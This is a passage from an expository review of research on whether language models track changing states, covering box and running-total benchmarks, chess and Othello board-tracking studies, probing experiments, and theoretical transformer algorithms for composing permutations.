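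Extra training on mathematics helped little. Fine-tuning Llama 7B on arithmetic raised its accuracy on changed boxes from 4.3 to 5.9 percent, still below the baseline. Mathematical training mostly lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy, which fell from 50 to 34 percent on boxes with one update. Models trained on mathematics in addition to code improved slightly at best. The 34-billion-parameter model, for example, went from 45.5 to 47.9 percent on boxes with at least one update.

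Alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and hold conversations, helped all the base models, especially small ones. Llama 2 7B's accuracy after one update rose from 5 to 36 percent, a larger gain than it got from code training. Small base models may therefore fail partly because they don't understand the task. The effect was mixed among models already trained on code. DeepSeek-Coder got worse, while the tuned Code Llama 70B was the best model in the study, with 64.9 percent accuracy on boxes with at least one update.

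These comparisons are strong evidence that further training on large amounts of code helps, but they don't show that code itself is the cause. Each code model had more training than its partner, as well as a different kind, and no third model received the same amount of additional ordinary text. General training data now commonly includes code too, so the comparison is between less code and more. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their mathematical datasets differed in size and format, and one was about a hundred times smaller than Code Llama's code data. The weak results for mathematics therefore don't show that code is special among structured kinds of text.

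Researchers still use the puzzle to test newer models. In 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B does well on problems with several updates. They found that models gather the relevant information in parallel when they reach the question, and that the models' way of marking removed objects is fragile, which predicts some of their errors.

### Objects in stories

The boxes puzzle may underestimate small models because it reads more like a program than a story. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) generated short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places. The question is where one object ends up. They tested base models by checking whether each model gave a correct continuation a higher probability than an incorrect one, so guessing would be right half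 the time.

In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report human-level accuracy from 410 million parameters upward, without specialization in code. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect even on the most complicated stories. Replacing the objects with made-up words or implausible things made little difference, so the models were not relying on where such objects usually are.

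This is evidence that a model doesn't need billions of parameters or training on a lot of code to follow an object at all. But the questions are easier than those about boxes. An object's place depends only on its last move, while the contents of a box depend on every update that put something in or took something out. Choosing the more likely of two endings is also easier than listing a set of objects exactly. When the models had to produce the place themselves, the base models did no better than chance, and instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models ranged from 55.3 percent at 1 billion parameters to 93.5 percent at 32 billion.

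The human comparison is weaker than the title suggests. Participants averaged 79.3 percent when choosing an answer and 75.3 percent when writing one, but they had at most 40 seconds to read each story and saw the question only afterwards. A transformer can draw on every word of the story when it answers. Kim and Schuster argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and said that they themselves had no trouble with the boxes when they could do so.

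### Running totals in newer models

A more recent test uses scores instead of boxes. In *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three people start with points, and each update adds points, takes them away or transfers them from one person to another. Suppose Leo and Carol each have 15 points. Carol gives Leo two, then Leo loses two and later three more, so he ends with 12. The order of the updates doesn't affect the final total, so the problem is easier in principle than composing swaps.

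The main test has 60 items with three, five or seven updates. The model must reply with one number and may produce at most 16 tokens, which leaves little room for written steps. Hou and colleagues excluded items in which the person's score ends where it started, so copying the starting score always fails. A blind guess would rarely succeed. Across 18 models, accuracy was 31.7 percent on the main test, compared with 84.9 percent on a separate set of single additions and subtractions.

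Accuracy fell as the updates changed the score in question more often, from 52.4 percent for one change to 32.2 percent for two, 21.5 percent for three and 18.2 percent for four or more. The models got 88.0 percent of the same items right when they could write out their steps.

The 31.7 percent average combines very different results, and truncated answers account for part of it. The middle column below comes from a version with the same token limit but firmer instructions to give only the number.

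| Model | Main test | Firmer instructions | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 65% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| All 18 models | 32% | 40% | 88% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit the token limit on all 60 items and Claude Opus 4.5 on 45, so their scores mostly reflect a failure to answer briefly. Hou and colleagues warn against reading such scores as evidence that the models cannot solve the problems. Truncation does not explain the overall gap, because without the four models that hit the limit on most items, accuracy is still 39 percent on the main test and 87 percent on single steps. The best models can handle a few such updates without writing anything down. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, although a short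 answer alone cannot rule out hidden computation.

All of them did poorly on longer sequences. Accuracy fell from 44.4 percent with three updates to 0.8 percent with 100, and from 50 updates on, no model got more than 2 of 20 items right. Formatting was not the main problem at 100 updates, since 329 of the 360 replies contained exactly one number, as required, and 326 of those numbers were wrong. The results do not cleanly measure how much each additional update lowers accuracy, because Hou and colleagues generated new items for each length instead of extending the same ones, and the count includes updates to all three people.

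Another of their experiments comes closer to such a measure. Each sequence had nine steps, three of which changed one person's score by a single point. The model had to say what the score was after the first, second or third of these changes. Accuracy fell from 53.3 to 36.4 and then 30.0 percent, although the list of updates stayed the same.

Here too, accuracy depended on the kind of update. The models were right 90 percent of the time when updates directly assigned a colour, place or status, but about 64 percent of the time for lists of permissions or inventory items, which grow and shrink like the contents of a box. The comparison is loose because the answers differ in form. Transfers between people may be especially hard. On 30 test items with only gains and losses, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 95 percent, far above their scores on the main test, though in 7 of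 the 30 no update affected the person in question.

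## Do models know the board after a list of moves?

General-purpose models that answer directly get most squares of a chessboard right after ten moves but seldom get the whole position right. The best reasoning models almost always do. Models trained only on lists of moves build an internal record of the board that researchers can read and edit, though the record is less reliable in positions unlike those in training. Both results are easy to overrate, because a list of moves reveals much more about a board than a list of swaps does about a row of cups.

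### How moves and positions are written

The two-square notation described earlier is called UCI, after the Universal Chess Interface. It doesn't name the piece being moved, so the reader must know which piece is on the starting square. Castling appears only as the king's move, such as e1g1, so the reader must also move the rook. An en passant capture removes a pawn from a square that the notation doesn't mention. Game databases usually use a format called PGN, in which "Nf3" means that a knight goes to f3. The reader must know the position to tell which square the knight came from.

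Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, records a position in one line. After White plays e2e4 and Black replies e7e5, the line is:

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 2`

The first part lists the eight rows from Black's side to White's. Capital letters are white pieces, small letters are black ones, and digits count empty squares, so "pppp1ppp" means four black pawns, one empty square and three more black pawns. The remaining fields give the side to move (w), the castling rights (KQkq), any en passant square (here none), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the current full-move number. A half-move, or ply, is one move by one player.

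### Can general-purpose models write the position?

Aidan Cooper's *PGN2FEN* (2025) tests board tracking directly. The model reads a list of moves in PGN and must return the exact FEN line for the final position. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) describes the test as showing that models can fail to reconstruct the board, or even to produce a legal one, over long games.

Under exact matching, a board with one misplaced pawn scores the same as a board full of errors. *Tracking World States with Language Models*, by Harang and colleagues, therefore compares the legal moves available in the predicted position with those available in the true one. A misplaced pawn in a blocked corner may change few of them. If the model places every piece correctly but gets the side to move wrong, all 64 squares match but the legal moves are completely different. Harang and colleagues conclude that models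 have trouble keeping a coherent position over long sequences, and Cooper's stricter test suggests the same.

*MET-Bench* shows how much the choice of measure matters. It uses real games and gives the model the starting position in FEN, followed by ten half-moves in UCI. About 16 of the 64 squares differ after these moves, so a model that copies the starting position gets 75 percent of squares right. The benchmark also reports accuracy on the changed squares alone and the share of positions that are exactly right. The tests used 500 games for ordinary models and 100 for reasoning models.

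| Model and condition | All squares | Changed squares | Exact position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the starting position | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 92% | 82% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 96% | 90% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct, five solved examples | 99% | 98% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, written steps | 99.5% | 99% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 77% | 76% | 39% |
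| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 99.9% | 100% | 97% |
| o3, reasoning | 99.9% | 100% | 99% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 96 percent of squares right in the direct condition, which means two or three squares were wrong in the average position. GPT-4o was clearly doing more than copying, since it got four in five changed squares right, but it produced the exact position in only one game in fifty.

Writing out the steps did not help every model. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on all squares fell from 76 to 67 percent and GPT-4.1 nano's from 78 to 49 percent, well below what they would have scored by copying the starting position. Only 5 percent of GPT-4o mini's final positions were legal. A weak model has more chances to make a mistake when writing out a chess position, which has 64 squares and a compressed notation, than when rewriting four letters after each swap.

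Some of the figures also depend on how the benchmark handles unusable replies. For GPT-4.1 with written steps, *MET-Bench* reports 98 percent accuracy on all squares and 71 percent on changed squares. The two figures cannot come from the same set of replies, because even perfect accuracy on the unchanged squares would give a total of only 93 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low scores may have a similar cause. A third of its positions were illegal, even though it solved the benchmark's cup problems perfectly.

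Ten half-moves after the starting position, a game is usually still in the opening, and a model may have seen the same position many times. Wen and colleagues avoid this by starting from positions at least 30 half-moves into games broadcast online. The model gets the position in FEN and must give the FEN that results after 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 more moves, with 100 problems for each range. It may write out its reasoning, and an answer counts as correct only if the full FEN line matches exactly.

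They report these problems together with eight other kinds of question about the rules, such as listing legal moves or finding the piece that gives check. GPT-5 with reasoning got 97 percent of all 1,100 questions right, which means at most 38 errors, allowing for rounding. Even if every error fell on the 300 state-tracking problems, GPT-5 solved at least 87 percent of them. So a reasoning model from 2025 could update an unfamiliar middlegame position through as many as 15 moves and usually get every field right.

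Models can have trouble just reading the starting position. Wen and colleagues examined GPT-5's mistakes across the whole benchmark and found cases in which it confused a knight's square or invented pieces. When they added a plain list of pieces and squares to the prompts for two weaker models, Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5 to 23.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1 to 31.0 percent. A model that fails to update a FEN position may therefore have misread it before the first move.

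*MET-Bench* extended the list to 100 moves and let the models write out their steps. Models without reasoning training lost accuracy sharply after a few moves, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode declined much more slowly. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer but small model, got 93 percent of squares right after ten moves with written steps, less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Why three cups can be harder than a chessboard

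The same benchmark includes the game of three cups and a ball. After ten swaps written as text, nine models answering directly scored between 31 and 35 percent, about the 33 percent expected from guessing. The nine included the models that got most of the changed squares right in chess. Giving the models five solved examples made no clear difference. When they wrote out their steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini found the ball every time, and all eight reasoning models did too.

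A model can place most of 32 chess pieces but fail to locate one ball in the cup task, partly because the chess answer is longer. The cup answer is a single digit, while a FEN line takes many tokens, each with its own pass through the layers. The model can look up the moves that affected one part of the board, write that part, and go on to the next. Familiarity probably helps too, because chess games in these notations are common on the web.

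The updates account for the larger part. If a long list of moves contains g1f3 and no later move starts or ends on f3, that square is occupied, whatever happened before. If the last move involving a square started there, the square is empty. Apart from castling and en passant, a model can tell which squares are occupied by finding the last move that started or ended on each one, just as it can find the last value assigned to a variable.

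Identifying the piece that stands there takes more work. The model can trace it back from f3 to g1, where White's knight starts. A piece that has moved five times must be traced back through five moves, but many pieces in a real game have moved only once or twice. A guess based only on the piece's last move will also often be right, because only a knight can move from g1 to f3, and only a bishop or a queen can travel five squares along a diagonal.

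Swaps provide no such clues. "2 swap 3" doesn't indicate which cup had the ball, so the answer always depends on the earlier swaps. The proof that chess can be as hard as S5 uses a special position that removes the clues ordinary games provide.

In Othello, even more of the board can be read directly from the list of moves. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never move or leave the board. The occupied squares are therefore the four filled at the start plus every square in the list of moves, regardless of their order.

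Only the colours need tracking, and they too can be partly inferred from recent moves. A disc has the colour of whoever last placed or flipped it. The disc just played has the mover's colour, as does at least one neighbour that the move flipped. But to determine exactly which discs flipped, a model needs the colours along the whole line, and those depend on earlier moves. Othello therefore requires real state tracking, although a model that uses only the latest moves can still predict colours far above chance.

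### Reading the board from models trained on moves

The direct-answer results don't show whether a model represents the board in its hidden states or works out each square only when it has to write it. Researchers have studied this question mostly in small transformers trained only on games. These models learn to predict the next move, and their training data doesn't include the board.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on chess games in UCI notation. After a list of moves, they gave the model the first square of the next move and checked whether it continued with a square that the piece there could legally reach. With enough training games, the models did this with high accuracy. With fewer games, including the names of some pieces in the training text helped. Accuracy dropped considerably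 when the models could not attend to the entire game, as one would expect if the model sometimes has to trace a piece back to its starting square.

Predicting legal moves is only indirect evidence that a model knows the board, since it might learn which moves tend to follow which without representing the position. *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of the inner workings of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on about 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorized games cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves was almost as accurate when tested on those games.

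They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted values from the hidden state, were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 percent at the model's best layer, compared with about 26 percent when trained on a network with random weights. The random network is the right baseline because even an untrained network passes on some information about which moves occurred.

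To test whether the model used this board, the researchers adjusted the hidden states until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour, then let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the model's ten highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors, measured against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. Edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, so they did not merely push the model towards another familiar game.

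Changing one disc can make moves on distant squares legal or illegal. The model's predictions changed accordingly, so the later layers must have been using the colours from the edited hidden states.

### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simpler form than the failure of the earlier linear probes had suggested. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour, which the earlier probes were trained to read. Linear probes trained to read "mine", "theirs" or "empty" were more than 99 percent accurate in the later layers.

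A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "theirs" one turn later. To recover the disc's colour, a probe must combine that label with whose turn it is. The disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's. This is the exclusive-or function, which no linear classifier can compute, but the more powerful probes in the earlier study could.

The new reading made editing simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could turn "mine" into "theirs" by adding a fixed direction to the hidden state. The predicted legal moves changed about as reliably as with the earlier method. Using these labels also makes sense for the model, because the rules are the same for both players when the board is described from the mover's side.

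Karvonen (2024) found a similar record of the board in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. His models learned to predict the next character in real chess games written in PGN. Linear probes that also classified pieces relative to the player making the move identified the contents of 99.2 percent of squares. When he removed a piece from the internal board, the model more often chose moves that were legal without that piece. The model also estimated the players' skill, which helps to predict human moves. Adding a "skill" direction to its hidden states raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

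Accuracy per square can again overstate how often a probe recovers the complete position. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.2 percent accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right in about 60 percent of positions. The true share may be higher, because errors probably cluster in difficult positions.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the Othello result depends on one small network by training seven language models on the game: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, and that matching these features to the board without labelled examples was up to 99 percent accurate. The study extends the finding to much larger designs that developers also use for ordinary language. But much of this evidence concerns the board's layout,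 such as which squares are adjacent. The layout never changes, so learning it is necessary for tracking the discs but does not show that a model tracks them correctly.

All these models were trained on the game itself, so their results don't show that a general-purpose model represents the board internally when a chess game appears among other text.

### One rule or many?

*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 analysis of the model's internal units, suggests that the board the probes read is produced by many rules tied to particular squares, rather than by the general rules of Othello applied after every move. It found that many units respond to a particular combination of moves and discs in a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just played on a certain square, and the next square holds an opposing disc with one of the player's own discs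 behind it, then the middle disc now belongs to that player.

This is consistent with the editing experiments, since the later layers still depend on the resulting board, however the model computed it. But the model may make mistakes in unusual positions, because a collection of local rules works only in the cases it covers, whereas the general rule applies to any line of discs. Several local rules may also affect the same disc and occasionally combine to produce the wrong result.

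Local rules also fit the way a transformer processes text. If a few recent moves and some nearby discs usually determine a square's colour, the model doesn't have to work through sixty moves one after another. Similar rules would be of little use for S5, where no small group of recent updates determines the position of any object.

### When legal moves hide a wrong state

A model that works from incomplete rules may still produce legal next moves nearly all the time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed tests for this problem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a fact about systems with finitely many states. Two histories that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations, but if they lead to different states, some continuation is allowed after only one of them.

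Their compression test takes pairs of histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. In chess, the moves g1f3, g8f6, b1c3 lead to the same position as b1c3, g8f6, g1f3, so a model that tracks the board correctly should accept the same moves after either. Their distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Both tests look more than one move ahead because two quite different boards can have nearly the same legal next moves.

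Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. Both predicted legal moves almost perfectly, but only the version trained on random games did well on the tests. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so training on their games does little to teach a model what those moves would do.

The contrast was sharper in a model trained on taxi routes through New York. It nearly always proposed turns that were possible at the current junction and could find routes to a destination. But the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and many of its routes failed when it was forced to take a few detours. Testing only the accuracy of its next turn would have missed these errors.

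These results limit how far the original Othello finding extends, but they don't refute it, since the model trained on random games passed. A probe trained and tested on ordinary games can show that the board is usually readable in those games, but a model may still treat equivalent histories differently or lose track of the board after moves that players rarely make.

### Predicting the exact position after every move

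*Chess-World-Model* tests the same weakness without probes. It trains models from scratch on 10 million games from the website Lichess to predict the state after every half-move. The state has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the other fields of a FEN record. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

The models then faced 10,000 new human games and 10,000 games of random legal moves. Random games run much longer, 328 half-moves on average against 69, so the researchers also cut them to the lengths of the human games. These are the transformer's exact scores, averaged over all positions:

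| Layers | Parameters | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 26.7% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 18 million | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 37 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |

Six layers are enough to track the board almost perfectly in human games, even though the average game has more than 60 moves. This is far more accurate than the direct answers of any general-purpose model in *MET-Bench*, but the training supplied the correct position after every move, which ordinary text almost never does.

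Memorized positions don't explain the high scores. About 17 percent of the opening sequences tested and 23 percent of the positions also occurred in the training games. When the researchers excluded either group, the six-layer transformer still scored 99.95 percent.

The random games show that the model's knowledge is still tied to human play. They follow the same rules as human games, and every move in them, taken as a pair of squares, also occurs in the training data. At equal lengths, the four-layer transformer made an error in 7.5 percent of positions in random games, compared with 0.14 percent in human games. The six-layer transformer tracked 99.6 percent of human games without error, but only 76.6 percent of the shortened random games. One would expect this pattern from rules that work well in familiar positions and less well elsewhere, although the scores alone cannot show what rules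 the network uses.

Adding layers narrowed the gap a great deal. The score on shortened random games rose from 12 percent with one layer to 97 percent with six, so a transformer trained only on human games can learn updates that carry over to very strange positions. This is evidence against attributing its success on human games to a shortcut alone.

The benchmark also shows that partial scores can be misleading. In human games, the one-layer transformer got 96 percent of individual labels right but the whole state right only 27 percent of the time. In full-length random games, the six-layer model still got 96 percent of labels right between half-moves 400 and 420, or about three errors per state, but it got fewer than one state in a thousand completely right.

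Some of those errors are in the move counters rather than the pieces. Averaged over the full-length random games, the six-layer transformer got all 64 squares right in 81 percent of positions and both move counters right in 85 percent. Human games seldom last long enough to provide training examples of the high move numbers that random games reach, so some of the collapse probably comes from unfamiliar numbers rather than a failure to track the board.

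The researchers gave the same task to three recurrent designs, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and SLiCE. With two layers, these scored between 97 and 99 percent on human games, far above the transformer's 74 percent. With six layers, all four designs scored above 99.9 percent. On shortened random games, the six-layer transformer came third, behind Mamba-3 at 99.0 percent and Gated DeltaNet at 98.7 percent but ahead of SLiCE at 96.6 percent. Recurrence made exact tracking much easier to learn in small models, but on human games the transformer caught up once it had six layers.

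## Which algorithms could a transformer use to combine updates?

A transformer could follow a sequence of swaps in several ways, which differ in how many layers they need and in what the hidden states contain along the way. Li and colleagues describe four candidates. In the table, a₁, a₂ and so on are the updates, one per token, and sₜ is the state after t updates. A product such as a₁a₂ means a₁ first and then a₂. Layer 0 is the input. (Li and colleagues number the updates from 0, so their formulas look slightly different.)

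| Algorithm | Content of the hidden state at token t after layer l | Layers for 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | aₜ while l < t, and sₜ from layer t on | 100 |
| Parallel | intermediate counts, then sₜ from some fixed layer on | the same at any length (4 for S3) |
| Associative | the product of the last 2ˡ updates, or of all t if there are fewer | 7 |
| Parity-associative | the parity of sₜ, and the rest of the product of the last 2ˡ updates | 7, plus a few for parity |

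### One update per layer

In the sequential algorithm, layer t takes the state from token t − 1, applies update aₜ and stores the result at token t. In the earlier example, ABC undergoes four swaps, first of positions 1 and 2, then of positions 2 and 3, then both swaps again in the same order. After layer 1, the first token holds BAC and the other three still hold their swaps. The second token gets BCA in layer 2, the third gets CBA in layer 3, and the fourth gets CAB in layer 4.

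Each layer could instead handle ten updates at once, so a hundred updates would take only ten layers. But Liu and colleagues point out that unless the network used the problem's structure, it would need a separate response to every possible sequence of ten updates. With the 120 permutations of S5 as updates, there are about 6 × 10²⁰ such sequences.

### Merging updates into blocks

The associative algorithm combines only two things at a time, but it does so all along the sequence at once. For the four swaps, the merges that lead to the answer form a tree:

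```
swap 1,2    swap 2,3        swap 1,2    swap 2,3
      \      /                    \      /
     ABC → BCA                   ABC → BCA
              \                 /
                  ABC → CAB
```

Each pair of swaps moves the front object to the back, as before. The sequential algorithm needs four layers to reach CAB, and the tree algorithm needs two.

The regrouping works because permutation composition is associative, so ((a₁a₂)a₃)a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). Both sides apply the same four updates in the same order and differ only in which products are computed first.

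The second pair of swaps can be merged before anyone knows the state it will act on, so the blocks in the tree are maps from an earlier state to a later one. "ABC → BCA" in the right-hand block means "move the front object to the back". The objects actually stand in the order BCA when that block begins. The full contents of the hidden states show the difference. Here x is the swap of positions 1 and 2, and y is the swap of positions 2 and 3:

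| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | x | y | x | y |
| Layer 1 | x | xy | yx | xy |
| Layer 2 | x | xy | xyx | xyxy |
| True state | BAC | BCA | CBA | CAB |

After layer 1, token 3 holds yx, which would turn ABC into CAB. The true state at that point is CBA, but the hidden state doesn't yet contain enough information to determine it. Once a token's product includes every update from the first through its own, applying that product to the known starting order gives the state.

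Maps can also describe updates that aren't permutations. Liu and colleagues write a map as a list that gives the new state for each possible old one. With three states, [1 1 2] sends states 1 and 2 to state 1, and state 3 to state 2. A plain assignment is a list whose entries are all the same. This works for any system with finitely many states, but the list needs one entry per state. Five positions need only five entries, whereas chess would need one for every possible board position, unless the model found a more compact description.

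### Seven layers for a hundred updates

In layer l, token t merges its own block with the one that ends 2ˡ⁻¹ tokens earlier. The blocks therefore cover 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates after the first six layers, and a seventh layer is enough for up to 128. The general formula is ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers for T updates, so a million updates would take 20. (Li and colleagues' printed rule leaves out the rounding. Taken literally, it stops merging one layer too early when the number of updates isn't a power of two.)

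Merging uses fewer layers but takes 573 compositions for all 100 tokens, compared with 99 when each state is computed from the one before. The extra compositions add little to a transformer's computation, since a transformer processes every token in every layer anyway.

Liu and colleagues take this method from a 1986 algorithm by Daniel Hillis and Guy Steele. The general operation is an associative scan, which *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) defines as turning a list a₁, a₂, …, a_L into its running products a₁, a₁a₂, …, a₁a₂…a_L. Some recurrent networks use a scan to process a whole text in parallel during training.

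Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out the scan with one layer per doubling. Each layer has two attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism). In layer l, one head attends to the token itself and the other to the token 2ˡ⁻¹ places back, and the small network that follows composes the two maps. The construction represents positions as points on a circle, so looking back a fixed distance is a rotation. The points get closer together as the text grows, so the attention weights must be larger to distinguish them.

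Merrill and Sabharwal object that this proof describes an unusual transformer. Its weights depend on the length of the input, it relies on special position encodings, and it leaves out the connections that normally carry each layer's input forward to the next. Their version avoids all three. It uses the same weights for every length and repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then adds nine more, so 100 updates take 65 layers. The formula quoted earlier gives 33 if each layer can have its own weights, chosen for that length. Most of the extra layers are used for bookkeeping, such as dividing position numbers to determine which tokens should combine.

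*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a more recent proof that follows Liu and colleagues closely but represents positions with more dimensions instead of more precise numbers. This technique doubles the depth. Seven is therefore the number of merging steps, and the proofs give only upper limits on how many layers a real model needs for each step.

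Merrill and Sabharwal also show more generally that if b layers can combine two items with an associative operation, then a number of layers proportional to b log n can combine n of them. One example is multiplying a long list of matrices from a fixed set.

### A fixed number of layers for three objects

The parallel algorithm is faster still, but it works only for problems that reduce to a few counts, of which parity is the simplest. If attention weights every earlier token equally, its output is the share of updates that are odd, and the small network after it can convert that share into a count and then into "odd" or "even". One layer is enough at any length, although the network in Liu and colleagues' construction must be wide enough to hold an answer for every possible count. A plain assignment also takes one layer, because attention can select the most recent token that set a value.

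For S3, a solution can combine parity with a rotation. Let r be the move that takes the front object to the back. Any order of three objects results from an optional swap of positions 1 and 2, followed by zero, one or two moves r. For example, swapping positions 2 and 3 is the same as swapping positions 1 and 2 and then doing r once (ABC, BAC, ACB). Every update therefore has a parity, which is odd if it includes the swap, and a rotation of 0, 1 or 2, which is the number of moves r. The rotations add up modulo 3, except that an update with odd parity reverses the sign of the running total before adding its own rotation.

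A swap reverses the direction of the rotations before it, which makes them harder to combine. Doing r and then swapping positions 1 and 2 has the same effect as making that swap and then doing r backwards. A rotation therefore counts as positive if an even number of odd updates come after it, and as negative otherwise. The model has no access to later updates when it processes a token, so Liu and colleagues choose each rotation's sign from the parity up to and including that update. They then add up the signed rotations and reverse the sign of the sum if the final parity is odd. This works because the number of odd updates up to a rotation plus the number after it equals the total.

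| Update | Its rotation | Parity so far | Signed rotation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swap 1,2 | 0 | odd | 0 | 0 |
| swap 2,3 | 1 | even | +1 | 1 |
| swap 1,2 | 0 | odd | 0 | 1 |
| swap 2,3 | 1 | even | +1 | 2 |

The final parity is even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. The total is 2, so the front object moves to the back twice and the answer is CAB. With only the first two swaps, the original order gives a total of 1 and the answer BCA. Reversing them puts the rotation at a point of odd parity, so it counts as −1, which equals 2 modulo 3 and gives CAB. The two counts can reflect the order of the updates because the sign of each rotation depends on the parity when it occurs.

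The procedure takes four layers: one for parity, one to set the signs, one to add up the rotations and one to correct the sign of the total. Liu and colleagues compare it to tracking a car that can drive forward or turn around on a circular road. Once it is known which way the car faces at each moment, its position can be found by adding the moves in one direction and subtracting those in the other.

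Similar constructions exist for every group that breaks down into counters, including S4, the group of rearrangements of four objects. A general bound for such groups shows that S4 needs at most 13 layers, however many updates there are. The associative algorithm can handle 8,192 updates with 13 layers, so a constant-depth method isn't necessarily shallower at practical lengths.

With five objects, the method can track only parity. The even rearrangements form a group called A5, which does not break down into smaller parts, so there is no second counter to add. Another constant-depth method could exist for S5 only if TC0 and NC1 turn out to be equal.

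### Parity first, then the rest

The parity-associative algorithm uses the parity shortcut to narrow down the state and merges blocks to determine the rest. Li and colleagues describe the hidden state as two registers, one for the parity of the current state and one for whatever else is needed to identify it. A few early layers fill in the parity, and merging blocks gradually fills in the other register. In the four-swap example, parity first reduces the possibilities to ABC, BCA and CAB, and merging then picks out CAB.

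This saves no layers, because the merging takes as many layers as in the associative algorithm, whose final product already includes the parity. Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal of this method. They included it because it helps to explain the behaviour of models they trained.

They leave open how the second register is merged. For S3, the signs above suggest one way. When two blocks join, the earlier block's rotation keeps its sign if the later block is even and changes it if odd. The later block's parity is the difference between the parities already stored at the two tokens, so this merge requires no further information. S5 has no such simple rule, because the rest of its state is not a count.

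### What probes should find

Each algorithm should produce a recognizable pattern, or signature, in probe accuracy. Li and colleagues use two sets of linear probes, one for the state and one for its parity.

With the sequential algorithm, the model has computed the first l states by layer l, so the share of readable states in a sequence of T tokens grows linearly, as l/T. With the associative algorithm, the share is 2ˡ/T, which doubles with each layer. With the parallel algorithm, the states at all tokens become readable at the same layer, however long the sequence is.

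The probe will also get some answers right by chance, which changes the expected scores for S3. The table assumes 100 random updates and one layer per step. Where the state is not yet available, the probe picks at random from six orders, or from three if it can already decode the parity.

| After layer | Sequential | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 35% |
| 3 | 19% | 23% | 39% |
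| 5 | 21% | 43% | 55% |
| 6 | 22% | 70% | 76% |
| 7 | 23% | 100% | 100% |

The associative and parity-associative curves have the same basic shape, but the parity probe distinguishes them. The parity probe's accuracy should reach 100 percent within the first few layers under the parity-associative algorithm, long before the state probe's does. In the associative algorithm, the parity of a long sequence isn't available until the state is.

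A linear probe may fail to find an order's parity even when the model represents the order itself. Suppose a model represents the six orders as points around a circle, with odd and even orders alternating. A linear probe can pick out each point, but no straight line separates the three odd points from the three even ones. Li and colleagues therefore allow that, in the associative case, the parity probe may either improve along with the state probe or stay at chance throughout.

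### What patching should find

In what they call prefix patching, Li and colleagues change only the first update, then replace the hidden states of the first t tokens at one layer with those from the original run. The model gives its original answer again only if the replaced states include the one that carries the effect of the first update towards the last token.

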